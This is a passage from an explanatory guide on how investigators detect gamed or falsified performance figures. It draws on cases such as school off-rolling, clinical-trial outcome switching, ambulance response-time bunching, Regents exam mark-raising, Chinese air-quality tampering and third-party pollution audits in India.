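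Tes' *Off-rolling* reports that the institute's second report, in October 2019, used a revised method and found that one in ten pupils had an unexplained exit. According to Tes, the institute said it could not conclusively call these exits off-rolling because the figures did not show whether they were in the pupils' interests. The institute's later report, *Unexplained school transfers and managed moves* (2024), found that about 6 per cent of pupils finishing in 2019 had an unexplained transfer between schools. That is a different measure, so the lower share is not evidence of a fall.

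Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, looked at pupils who left shortly before their exams. Its report *Off-rolling* (2019) identified about 340 schools with exceptional pupil movement two years running, which lost an average of 13 pupils each between Year 10 and Year 11. If a year group of 180 has a pass rate of 60 per cent, losing 13 pupils who would all have failed raises the rate to 64.7 per cent. But Ofsted did not know where about half of all the pupils who left had gone, and it warned that there could be legitimate reasons for the movement. Some families emigrate, for example. FFT Education Datalab found that more than 22,000 pupils in the 2017 year group had left state education altogether, up from around 20,000 in earlier years, and could not say whether emigration explained the increase.

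An outside body can decide some cases. In 2025 schools asked the Department for Education for 9,659 amendments to the pupil data behind their results, and it rejected 3,300. It accepted all 26 requests about pupils who had died and all 328 about pupils who were not on the roll in January. This kind of check may not catch off-rolling, because a pupil whom a school pushed out in December would indeed not be on the roll in January.

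FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) suggests publishing results for everyone who started at the school, or weighting pupils by the number of terms they spent there. If the school that raised its pass rate from 60 out of 100 to 66.7 per cent by losing ten pupils lost them after 12 of the 15 terms, each would count as 0.8 of a pupil and the rate would be 60 out of 98, or 61.2 per cent. Weighting would lower the rate by the same amount if the pupils had left because their parents moved house, unless someone recorded why each pupil left. In 2026 the government promised an annual review of pupil movements, but Schools Week's *Off-rolling curbs welcomed, but warnings over ‘gaps in data’* notes that schools still do not have to report reasons for departures other than permanent exclusions.

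### Measures missing from the report

An investigator can list the measures in each edition of an annual report and ask why any of them stopped. Sometimes the publisher announces the gap, as China did when it suspended its youth unemployment series, and sometimes the cause is plainly innocent. For example, England is not publishing Progress 8, a measure of pupils' progress during secondary school, for 2024–25 or the following year. Those pupils finished primary school in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic prevented the tests that provide the measure's starting point.

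A clinical trial should have a plan against which its reported results can be checked. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works, and usually several secondary outcomes. They enter these in a public register that records the date. Otherwise, they could measure ten outcomes and report only those that came out well. If the treatment does nothing and each of ten independent outcomes has a one-in-twenty chance of looking like a success, the chance of at least one apparent success is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

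Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They took each trial's planned outcomes from its protocol (the detailed plan of the trial) if a version dated before the trial began was public, and otherwise from the trial register. They judged the trials against the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which let researchers change outcomes if the article declares and explains the change, so they counted declared changes as correct. For each misreported trial, they sent the journal a correction letter.

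| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 23 of 58 |

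The low figures for primary outcomes in the *BMJ* and *Annals* are based on only four and nine outcomes, respectively. Across all five journals, the articles also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

These numbers measure misreporting, but not necessarily gaming, because the project did not test whether the changes made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of how switching outcomes affected statistical significance. Those studies found that switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials.

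The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and had no space for every secondary outcome. Yet its 22 articles included 63 new outcomes without declaring them as new. The editors of *Annals* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be unsuitable and that changing them is not bad science. That is a fair defence of changing outcomes, but not of leaving the changes undeclared. The *BMJ* formally corrected one article.

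The *New England Journal* also gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. They said that in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The project admitted two errors among 756 discrepancies. It was judging complaints against itself, but others could check its published coding sheets.

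### Plans that nobody checks

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 of the research teams. Some teams had sensible reasons for their changes. One had reported the length of hospital stay separately for survivors, because a treatment that kills patients early can appear to shorten their stay. Its article had not mentioned the change.

Another team complained that the project counted each time point as a separate outcome. The team's trial had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, so this way of counting added 21 undeclared outcomes to the project's total. The number of trials with a discrepancy is therefore easier to interpret than the number of outcomes.

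A third team said it had settled its outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. If so, it could not have chosen them to suit the results, even though the trial had already started. But the trial's register entries for February and July 2015 listed different outcomes, and neither list matched the June 2015 protocol. When a trial has several differing plans, its team can usually find one that fits the finished article.

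In 2005 a group of leading medical journals made trial registration a condition of publication. Goldacre and colleagues found little evidence that outcome reporting had improved much overall since then, and the journals' replies suggest why. *JAMA* said that inaccurate entries were more a matter for those who oversee the registers. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the project one to seven hours per trial. *Annals* preferred protocols to register entries, but none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial started. When the project requested a protocol that *Annals* had described as available, the manufacturer, Gilead, said it was confidential.

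Before relying on a registered plan, an investigator should find out who compares it with the results. The investigator should use the last version dated before the work began. Some registers keep earlier versions of each entry, so the investigator can see what the researchers changed later.

### The best of several attempts

Even a complete list of cases and measures does not show how many times someone ran the test. Scores vary by chance, so publishing only the highest favors lucky results. The table shows the average published score when all the versions tested are equally good, with a true score of 70. It assumes that the chance errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

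| Attempts | Excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts, so a rough estimate of that number is enough. Someone who suspects 10 attempts when there were 20 will underestimate the excess by only about 0.7 points.

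If the versions differ in quality, the winner is probably better than the rest, but by less than the difference in scores. If the true scores follow a bell curve as wide as that of the chance errors, the highest of ten scores exceeds that version's true score by an average of about 1.09 standard deviations of the chance errors (1.54/√2), or 2.2 points.

The investigator should ask for a log of every attempt, including unpublished ones, such as variants of an AI model that a developer tried privately on a public leaderboard. There can be good reasons to discard a run, such as a power failure halfway through. But if staff check only low-scoring runs for faults, the average of the runs they keep will be too high, even if every fault they found was real.

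If no log exists, someone can test the published version again on new questions. With ten equally good versions, the second score would average 70 rather than 73.1, because the luck that made the first score the highest does not carry over to the retest. Whoever runs the retest must commit beforehand to publishing the result, since otherwise a low score could be left out like those of the other versions.

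## Testing the figures for signs of manipulation

An investigator can look for patterns in the figures that honest recording would rarely produce, or compare the figures with a measure that the monitored body does not control. Investigators use these methods because they cannot rerun last year's ambulance calls the way a developer can retest an AI model on new questions.

### Bunching beside a target

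Bunching, the excess of values just on the favourable side of a target, is easiest to measure when the individual values are available. The investigator leaves out the values close to the target and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The investigator then compares the number of values recorded on each side of the target with the number the curve predicts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an ambulance service must reach emergencies within eight minutes. The predicted number of responses in each minute comes from a straight line fitted to the four one-minute intervals that do not border the eight-minute limit.

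| Response time | Arrivals recorded | Arrivals predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 minutes | 81 | 80 | +1 |
| 6 to 7 minutes | 69 | 70 | −1 |
| 7 to 8 minutes | 85 | 60 | +25 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 25 | 50 | −25 |
| 9 to 10 minutes | 41 | 40 | +1 |
| 10 to 11 minutes | 29 | 30 | −1 |

Counts of this size usually vary by seven or eight either way, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 25. More probably, someone recorded about 25 late arrivals as on time, half of the 50 expected in the first minute after the limit. If the service answered 1,000 calls and reported reaching 75 per cent of them in time, the true share would be 72.5 per cent.

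The equal size of the excess and the gap matters because if staff had deleted 25 late arrivals, or moved them to a less urgent category, there would be a gap after the limit but no excess before it. If they had started the clock a minute late on every call, the whole curve would have shifted and this test would not have detected it.

Real effort can also produce an excess of results just inside the target and a matching gap just outside it. A driver who sees that seven and a half minutes have passed may hurry through the last few streets and arrive just in time. To rule this out, the investigator needs to know whether the people being measured could see how close they were to the target and control the result precisely enough to meet it.

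From 1996, ambulance trusts in England had a target of reaching 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening ("category A") calls within eight minutes. Some trusts were managing only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. The target became a key one in the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent. The Commission for Health Improvement then found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show the two patterns its inspectors found. In some trusts the number of calls fell unevenly with each extra minute of response time, while in others it spiked at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes as under eight.

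The trusts' overall results also clustered around 75 per cent, a threshold effect that can occur without false records. There were strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, which would make more arrivals on time but leave rural patients waiting longer. The share of calls that trusts logged as category A, and therefore counted, ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

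### Exam marks in New York

High school students in New York State must pass the Regents examinations to graduate. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) analysed 1.6 million of these exams, taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. The marks run from 0 to 100, with important cut-offs at 55 and 65. At the time, teachers graded the exams of their own school's students, and the rules required them to regrade mathematics and science exams first marked between 60 and 64.

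Dee and colleagues fitted a curve to the marks, leaving out two ranges that began at 50 and 60 and ended just past each cut-off. They based the width of these ranges on the grading rules, which show which marks a teacher could raise to a pass with little effort. They then compared the actual marks with the curve, and averaged the number missing below the cut-offs and the excess at or just above them. They estimated that teachers had raised 43.9 per cent of the marks that would have been just below a cut-off. These made up about 6 per cent of all the exams, or more than 90,000.

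Students could not have caused this by aiming for a bare pass, because each exam has its own chart for converting correct answers into a final mark, and only the graders see it. The city's tests for younger pupils, which the state grades centrally, showed no jump at their cut-offs.

If the second grading had simply corrected mistakes, it would have lowered some marks as well as raised others, and the raised marks would not have stopped exactly at the pass mark. In mathematics and science, where a teacher could add single points, almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one more point on an essay usually added four points to the final mark, so a 63 became a 67, and the excess was spread over the marks just above the pass mark.

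After newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011, the state banned the second grading. In 2012 some schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools graded exams at central locations, and by June 2013 all the city's high schools used this system. By then 65 was the only cut-off that mattered to most students. The table shows the estimated share of marks just below 65 that teachers raised.

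| June exams | Grading rules | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with second grading | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, no second grading | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central grading everywhere | about zero | about zero |

The 2012 results are the most informative because students everywhere took the same exams that June, and the excess disappeared only where teachers from other schools graded them. Dee and colleagues could not tell whether central grading would have been enough without the earlier ban, because no school used central grading without the ban.

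### Air quality in Chinese cities

Chinese cities reported a daily air pollution index to the central government, which called any day with an index of up to 100 a "blue-sky day". A city received full marks for air quality in its annual assessment if at least 85 per cent of days qualified. For *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) obtained confidential daily readings for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010 and tested whether the number of days dropped suddenly just above an index of 100.

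The researchers tested the concentrations of each pollutant because the number of days at each index value can jump even without manipulation. For sulphur dioxide, one index point just above 100 covers three times as wide a range of concentrations as one just below it, so about three times as many days fall within it. A test of the index could therefore miss manipulation, which would reduce the number of days just above 100.

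For PM10, the particles responsible for about three-quarters of the days that failed the standard, Ghanem and Zhang found a significant drop in 61 cities, or 55 per cent of those tested. The test would flag about 5 per cent by chance alone. They flagged 23 per cent of cities for sulphur dioxide, which mattered much less to the count of blue-sky days. When they repeated the test at concentrations with no official meaning, they found almost no drops.

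Cities sometimes closed factories temporarily to reach their annual target, which did make the air cleaner. This could bring pollution below the cut-off on many days, but Ghanem and Zhang argue that it should not produce a sharp edge there, because the weather prevents a city from controlling its air quality so precisely. An ambulance driver has much more control over whether to arrive 20 seconds sooner.

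A city could produce a sharp edge without typing in a false number. A daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of valid readings, so a city could discard its worst hours by claiming that the equipment was faulty. A city that subtracted the same amount from every reading would leave no edge.

Ghanem and Zhang therefore also compared neighbouring cities in the same province on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rain, as measured by weather stations with no stake in the pollution figures. In nine of 13 pairs, the pollution index differed in ways that suggested manipulation, mostly on clear days with little wind. This is consistent with officials lowering readings near the cut-off when residents are unlikely to notice. It is weaker evidence than the jump because the comparison is only valid if two cities with the same weather have the same air, and a city with a steelworks may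 have dirtier air than its neighbour.

Later evidence supports the suspicion. Greenstone, He and colleagues report that recorded pollution rose after the switch to automatic monitors, although satellites showed no change in air quality.

### Waiting times in emergency departments

English hospitals had a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The distribution of waiting times also peaked at the limit, though much less sharply than that of ambulance response times. Some of this peak probably reflects real work, since staff can see how long patients have waited and next treat those close to the limit. For 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had.

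A higher response rate among patients with long waits is unlikely to explain the gap between the survey and the official figure on its own. If the official figure was correct, 4 per cent of patients waited over four hours, yet they made up 23 per cent of survey respondents. They would have had to be about seven times as likely to respond as everyone else.

Faulty memory is a more plausible explanation. It would account for the whole gap if one in five patients who left within four hours remembered staying longer than that. That is a lot, but many patients left shortly before the limit, and someone who was there for three hours and fifty minutes could easily say "more than four".

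The two sources may also have measured different things. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Patients would count that time, although the hospital's clock had not started. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals often brought in extra staff and cancelled operations in the weeks when performance was measured. If the patient survey covered other weeks, both figures could be accurate.

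The survey is more useful for judging the trend, because memory errors partly cancel out if they stay the same from year to year. The share of patients reporting a stay under four hours rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent in 2004/05. This suggests waits did get shorter, even if the official figures exaggerated how short they were.

### Vaccinations and payments

GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared official reports of how many children had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough with household surveys.

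| In 51 countries receiving payments, up to 2006 | Official reports | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated | 13.9 million | 7.4 million (5.7 to 9.2 million) |
| GAVI payments | $290 million paid | $150 million due ($115 to $184 million) |

Official figures also ran well ahead of surveys during an earlier vaccination campaign, so the gap in the table does not show that the payments caused the exaggeration. Lim and colleagues therefore allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected them all, and found that the gap widened significantly when a country received payments.

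David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive" in a commentary on the study, according to HealthDay's *Independent Audit of Global Child Immunizations Urged*. Parents can forget a dose, so surveys may count too few children. According to the Center for Global Development, the official count can be too high because health workers may tick a box without giving the injection, or vaccinate the same child more than once during a mass campaign, and because officials may inflate the totals. The center thought the true number usually lies between the survey and official figures.

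Payment could also lead a clinic to record injections that previously went unrecorded. Official figures would then rise faster than the survey figures while becoming more accurate, like the police figures for violence in England. Distinguishing this from exaggeration would require tracing a sample of recorded injections to the children. GAVI did not wait for such a check. Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008) reports that it froze the payments in December 2008.

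### Economic growth and light at night

Satellites can measure a country's brightness at night, which tends to increase as its economy grows and is hard for a government to falsify. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses this measure to compare the growth reported by democracies and autocracies.

Suppose that a 10 per cent increase in light goes with reported GDP growth of 3 per cent in democracies and 4.05 per cent in autocracies. If light and true growth are related in the same way everywhere, autocracies overstate their growth by 35 per cent (4.05/3 = 1.35). The two growth rates are invented, but 35 per cent is Martinez's actual estimate. An autocracy that really grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent.

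The relation between light and growth may differ in autocracies for reasons other than manipulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reports that Martinez tested the make-up of the economy, urbanisation and electricity use, and found that none explained the difference. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), gives stronger evidence against such explanations. It found that the difference was larger when growth was low, before elections, and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. A lasting feature of the economy, such as a large mining industry, would not normally have a different effect shortly before an election.

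The comparison also assumes that democracies report their growth accurately, although they may exaggerate it too. In a working paper, Chan and co-authors used night lights to study democracies and found that overstated growth tended to come before a rise in support for the government. If democracies overstated their growth by 10 per cent, the same comparison would imply that autocracies overstated theirs by 48.5 per cent (1.10 × 1.35 = 1.485).

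Errors in the light data are a less obvious problem. Martinez's data for 1992 to 2013 come from an older satellite system. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025), in *Lost in Translation?*, criticise economists for overestimating the precision of that system. Each observation covers about 25 square kilometres, compared with about half a square kilometre for the newer system. This blurring matters less for a whole country than for a village. But random errors also weaken the measured relation between light and growth, especially where light changes little.

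Suppose the true relation is the same everywhere, and the errors in measuring light have a variance of 1. If true changes in light have a variance of 4 in autocracies and 2 in democracies, the measured relation will be 4/5 as strong as the true one in autocracies and 2/3 as strong in democracies. Autocracies would then seem to overstate growth by 20 per cent (0.8/0.667 = 1.2), even if every government were honest. This could not easily explain why the difference grows before elections, but it does make the 35 per cent figure less certain than the general finding. That figure is also an average, so it cannot be used to correct one country's growth rate.

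### Digit tests

When figures have no target and no independent measure to compare them with, investigators sometimes examine the digits. In many collections of numbers that range from tens to millions, such as the populations of towns, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. According to Benford's law, the share beginning with digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). People who invent numbers often spread the first digits more evenly.

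The test is misleading when accurate figures would not follow Benford's law. Ambulance response times mostly lie within a narrow range, so many can begin with 7 and few with 1 without any manipulation. In a very large data set, even a trivial departure from the law is statistically significant. Final digits should be roughly equally common in long, precise numbers, but honest clerks who round to the nearest five or ten will produce too many fives and zeros.

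Manipulated figures can also pass a digit test, because numbers that follow Benford's law still follow it after someone multiplies them all by a constant such as 1.35. A digit test can help an investigator choose which records to examine first, but an odd result is much weaker evidence of manipulation than a jump in the distribution of reported values at a target.

### Who altered the figures, and why

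The Regents study gives strong evidence that teachers raised marks, but it does not identify which teachers did so, because the data do not show who graded each exam. Dee and colleagues found that schools where many marks were raised in one subject did not necessarily have many raised in others. The exception was the two history exams, which the same group of teachers probably graded. Mark-raising also persisted more strongly in subjects where fewer teachers had left. These patterns suggest that it depended on particular groups of graders and not just on orders from the head of the school.

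Dee and colleagues also tested the motive that most people would suspect, which is pressure on schools. Their evidence does not support it.

| Comparison | Share of marks just below a cut-off that teachers raised |
|---|---|
| Before and after the main school accountability systems | 60.0% and 42.4% |
| Schools that missed and met federal targets | 44.1% and 43.8% |
| Schools with the city's worst grades (D or F) and best grades (A or B) | 43.4% and 42.1% |
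| Schools with and without bonuses linked partly to results, in a randomised experiment | 41.3% and 44.2% |

Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers probably wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Having a mark raised increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. The researchers think some students moved on without learning the basics. A monitor who assumed that schools were chasing bonuses might have abolished the bonuses, and the marks would probably have stayed just as inflated.

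Ghanem and Zhang attribute the anomalies in the Chinese figures to local governments because the central agency, which had no local interest, told them it had compiled the reports faithfully. They call their evidence "suggestive" and could not say whether a station operator, a city official or a rule about faulty equipment produced the jump in any particular city.

Evidence about the people involved usually comes from documents, witnesses or an inspection of the equipment. In October 2016 the authorities arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into air-quality detectors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Xi'an's earlier readings had also looked odd, because in some weather conditions between 2001 and 2010 the index was hardly ever between 100 and 125. But the arrests do not show who produced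 those readings, or how. Yarn in a detector would probably lower high and low readings alike, which would not leave a gap just above 100.

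## Auditing the records and changing who records them

A gap or a jump in the figures shows an investigator where to look. An auditor has to go back to the cases themselves to find out how many records are wrong, and in which direction.

### Sampling the original events

The auditor should draw cases at random from the earliest records of events, such as a log of emergency calls. Reviewers who know the recording rule then classify each case without seeing how the police force classified it. It helps to give some cases to two reviewers. If they disagree about 8 per cent of them, an error rate of 8 per cent in the force's records may only mean that the rule is unclear.

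Suppose an auditor draws 500 calls from a force's log, and the reviewers judge that 400 of them reported a crime.

| Reviewers' decision | Force recorded a crime | Force recorded no crime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 324 | 76 | 400 |
| No crime | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 334 | 166 | 500 |

The force wrongly left out 76 of the 400 crimes, or 19 per cent. The standard error of that share is √(0.19 × 0.81/400), just under 2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 3.8 points. The true share is probably between 15.2 and 22.8 per cent. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, so the margin should be wider if one badly trained call handler made most of them.

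If the auditor had sampled the force's crime records instead, they would have missed all 76 omissions, because those crimes have no crime record. The auditor would have found only the 10 crimes out of 334 that the force should not have recorded, and concluded that it overstated crime by about 3 per cent. In fact, the force recorded 334 crimes when there were 400, an understatement of 16.5 per cent. For the same reason, an auditor looking for patients wrongly removed from a hospital waiting list has to sample referrals rather than the list.

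The direction of the errors can suggest a motive. If reviewers find 30 ambulance response times recorded on the wrong side of the target, and 24 of those errors favour the ambulance service, chance is an unlikely explanation. Thirty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about once in 700 attempts. But a misunderstood rule can also push most errors the same way, so the imbalance does not prove that anyone cheated.

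### Error, intent and the will to look

Between June and November 2002, the Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, made spot checks at 41 NHS trusts. Bevan and Hood report that it found errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts (46 per cent) and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three (7 per cent). The commission may have missed some deliberate cases, because a wrong entry rarely shows whether it was intentional.

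Both percentages measure the share of trusts with errors, not the share of records, so a trust with one faulty indicator counts the same as a trust where every indicator was wrong. The sample was also small. Even if the commission had chosen the trusts at random, three out of 41 would be compatible with deliberate misreporting at anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent of all trusts.

Nobody audited the performance data systematically, a gap that Bevan and Hood call the "audit hole". Central units tested the figures for completeness and consistency, but evidence of gaming mostly emerged by accident. The National Audit Office found improper changes to waiting lists at nine trusts in 2001. At five of them, the changes were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. Three of the nine had been making them for about three years or more.

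One possible reason for the gap is that ministers who take credit for shorter waits have little to gain from learning that part of the improvement is false. Bevan and Hood compare this to Admiral Nelson, who is supposed to have put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. They also cite Soviet supervisors, who had a stake in the same output figures as the factories they oversaw and tolerated or even encouraged false reporting. For England, they offer this explanation only as a suspicion.

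Bevan and Hood recommend a separate body to audit performance data, along with inspections at random times, because managers can prepare for a check they expect. A fixed statistical test has the same weakness. Applied to past records, one method of monitoring deaths among doctors' patients would have identified Harold Shipman in 1988. Bevan and Hood think that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have killed few enough patients to stay below it.

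### Who pays the auditor

An independent auditor is not enough if the organisation being audited can influence it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. A thorough audit cost about 20,000 to 40,000 rupees (roughly $430 to $850), but both plants and auditors said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

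In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to run a randomised trial of another system, which they describe in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Of 473 plants, 240 kept the old system and 233 joined the new one. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new system and paid them 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random 20 per cent of the visits, usually within days, because emissions change and a much later visit could not test the original reading. In the second year, auditors received between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on their accuracy.

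The independent checks exposed extensive false reporting under the old system. According to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when in fact 59 per cent did. The table shows how many particle readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

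| Plants | Auditors' readings | Independent checks | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

The new system roughly halved the excess. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that, across all pollutants, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to submit a false reading. Auditors could work in both groups of the trial, which GlobalDev, a blog on development research, takes as evidence that the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

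About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that plants under the new system polluted less. Average biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was about 150 milligrams per litre under the new system and 300 under the old. J-PAL puts the overall reduction in emissions at 28 per cent. But assigned auditors had reported readings 50 to 70 per cent higher than the other auditors did, so a regulator who looked only at the audit reports would have concluded that the new system increased pollution.

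Because the new system made all these changes at once, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The improvement also seems to have depended on the threat of punishment. Greenstone (2013) notes in a policy brief that plants reduced water pollution more than air pollution, and that the regulator was much more likely to punish violations of the water standards.

In the same project, Duflo and colleagues raised the number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at randomly chosen plants. The regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often as other plants, but imposed costly penalties on them only slightly more often. In a preliminary analysis, the extra inspections reduced pollution by an estimated 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.16. The new audits had reduced it by about 0.2, which is within that margin, so these results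 do not show that audits work better than inspections.

### Replacing the recorder with a machine

China automated the recording of air pollution, with different cities switching on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the readings just before and just after each switch. A jump on that day probably comes from the change in recording rather than a change in the air. Using 654 such comparisons, they found that reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the air did not change, the earlier figures were about 26 per cent too low (1 − 1/1.35).

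New instruments can also give higher readings than old ones without any cheating, which would be a break in series. But a technical difference should not depend much on how rich a city is, and Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities. They also found more where the air was dirtier, which fits either cheating or a change of instruments. The false figures had probably affected people's health precautions, since online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation.

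In late 2016 China's central government transferred the operation of about 1,500 monitoring stations from local governments to six private firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye argue that local governments then won over the firms by giving them other work. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Yang's (2026) slides discussing their paper, cities awarded a disproportionate share of contracts to the firm that ran their own stations, and afterwards pollution readings on the ground fell while satellite measurements did not. Fisman, Wang and Ye estimate that these arrangements cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's benefits in the affected cities.

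Yang doubts parts of this interpretation. A city may hire the firm already working there because doing so is convenient. Each satellite reading covers an area about 10 kilometres across, so the data could miss a real improvement near a station if polluting work had only moved a few kilometres away. Yang adds that the reform may still have helped, because officials who could once alter readings for free now had to award a contract first.

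Direct tampering also continued. In a 2018 case in the city of Linfen, people blocked the monitors' air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and pointed electric fans at the sampling ports, lowering readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the private operator.

### Improvements that were real

Figures can be falsified in many ways, so an improvement reported under a target may not be real. England's waiting-time targets are a good test of whether any such improvements are real, because the managers who reported the results could lose their jobs over them. Scotland had the same health policy until 1999, but after that it did not link waiting times to sanctions for managers or publish each hospital's figures.

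*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004, subtracting the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove trends that affected both.

| Measure | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait for non-emergency admission | 13 days shorter |
| Wait exceeded by one patient in ten | 55 days shorter |
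| Non-emergency admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission, all patients | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days of emergency admission for a heart attack | 2.1 percentage points lower |

Hospitals could shorten a patient's official wait by suspending the patient, which meant declaring them temporarily unable to have treatment. Propper and colleagues measured the time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself, so a suspension would not have shortened the wait they measured. But their data came from hospital records and left out patients whom hospitals removed from the list and never admitted.

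To look for gaming, Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals by the share of waiting patients who would exceed the waiting-time limit unless treated within three months. Each quarter, a hospital under heavy pressure (at the 90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients than one under light pressure (at the 10th), but it also removed about 180 more patients from the list and suspended about 70 more. Managers under pressure therefore treated more patients and also manipulated the list, although some of the removals and suspensions were probably legitimate.

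Another suspicious pattern had little to do with the targets. Treatments scheduled for medical reasons, such as courses of chemotherapy, did not count towards the limit, and their share of admissions rose by 9.5 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. But the rise had begun before the policy and was no greater in hospitals under more pressure.

England also increased its health spending in these years, but the fall in average and long waits remained after allowing for spending, staff and the population's health. In an earlier paper, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) estimated that the proportion of patients on the list who had waited more than six months fell by about 20 per cent relative to Scotland, and the proportion who had waited more than a year by nearly 60 per cent. Waits fell relative to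 Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the effect differed.

Propper and colleagues found no sign that the quality of care fell, and concluded that the removals and suspensions probably did little harm. That conclusion is much better supported for patients whom hospitals treated than for those who left the list untreated. The evidence that waits became shorter is also stronger than the evidence that shortening them harmed no one.

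Gwyn Bevan and Hood had documented the gaming, but Bevan also came to believe that the targets worked. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of his research, reports that Scotland later matched England's performance by making managers more accountable for targets. It recommends targets with sanctions where the measure is accurate and hard to manipulate, and gives ambulance response times as an example. This example is surprising because inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance trusts.

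### Rules for recording and correcting

A monitor can keep the benefits of a target and make false reporting harder, but each safeguard has a cost.

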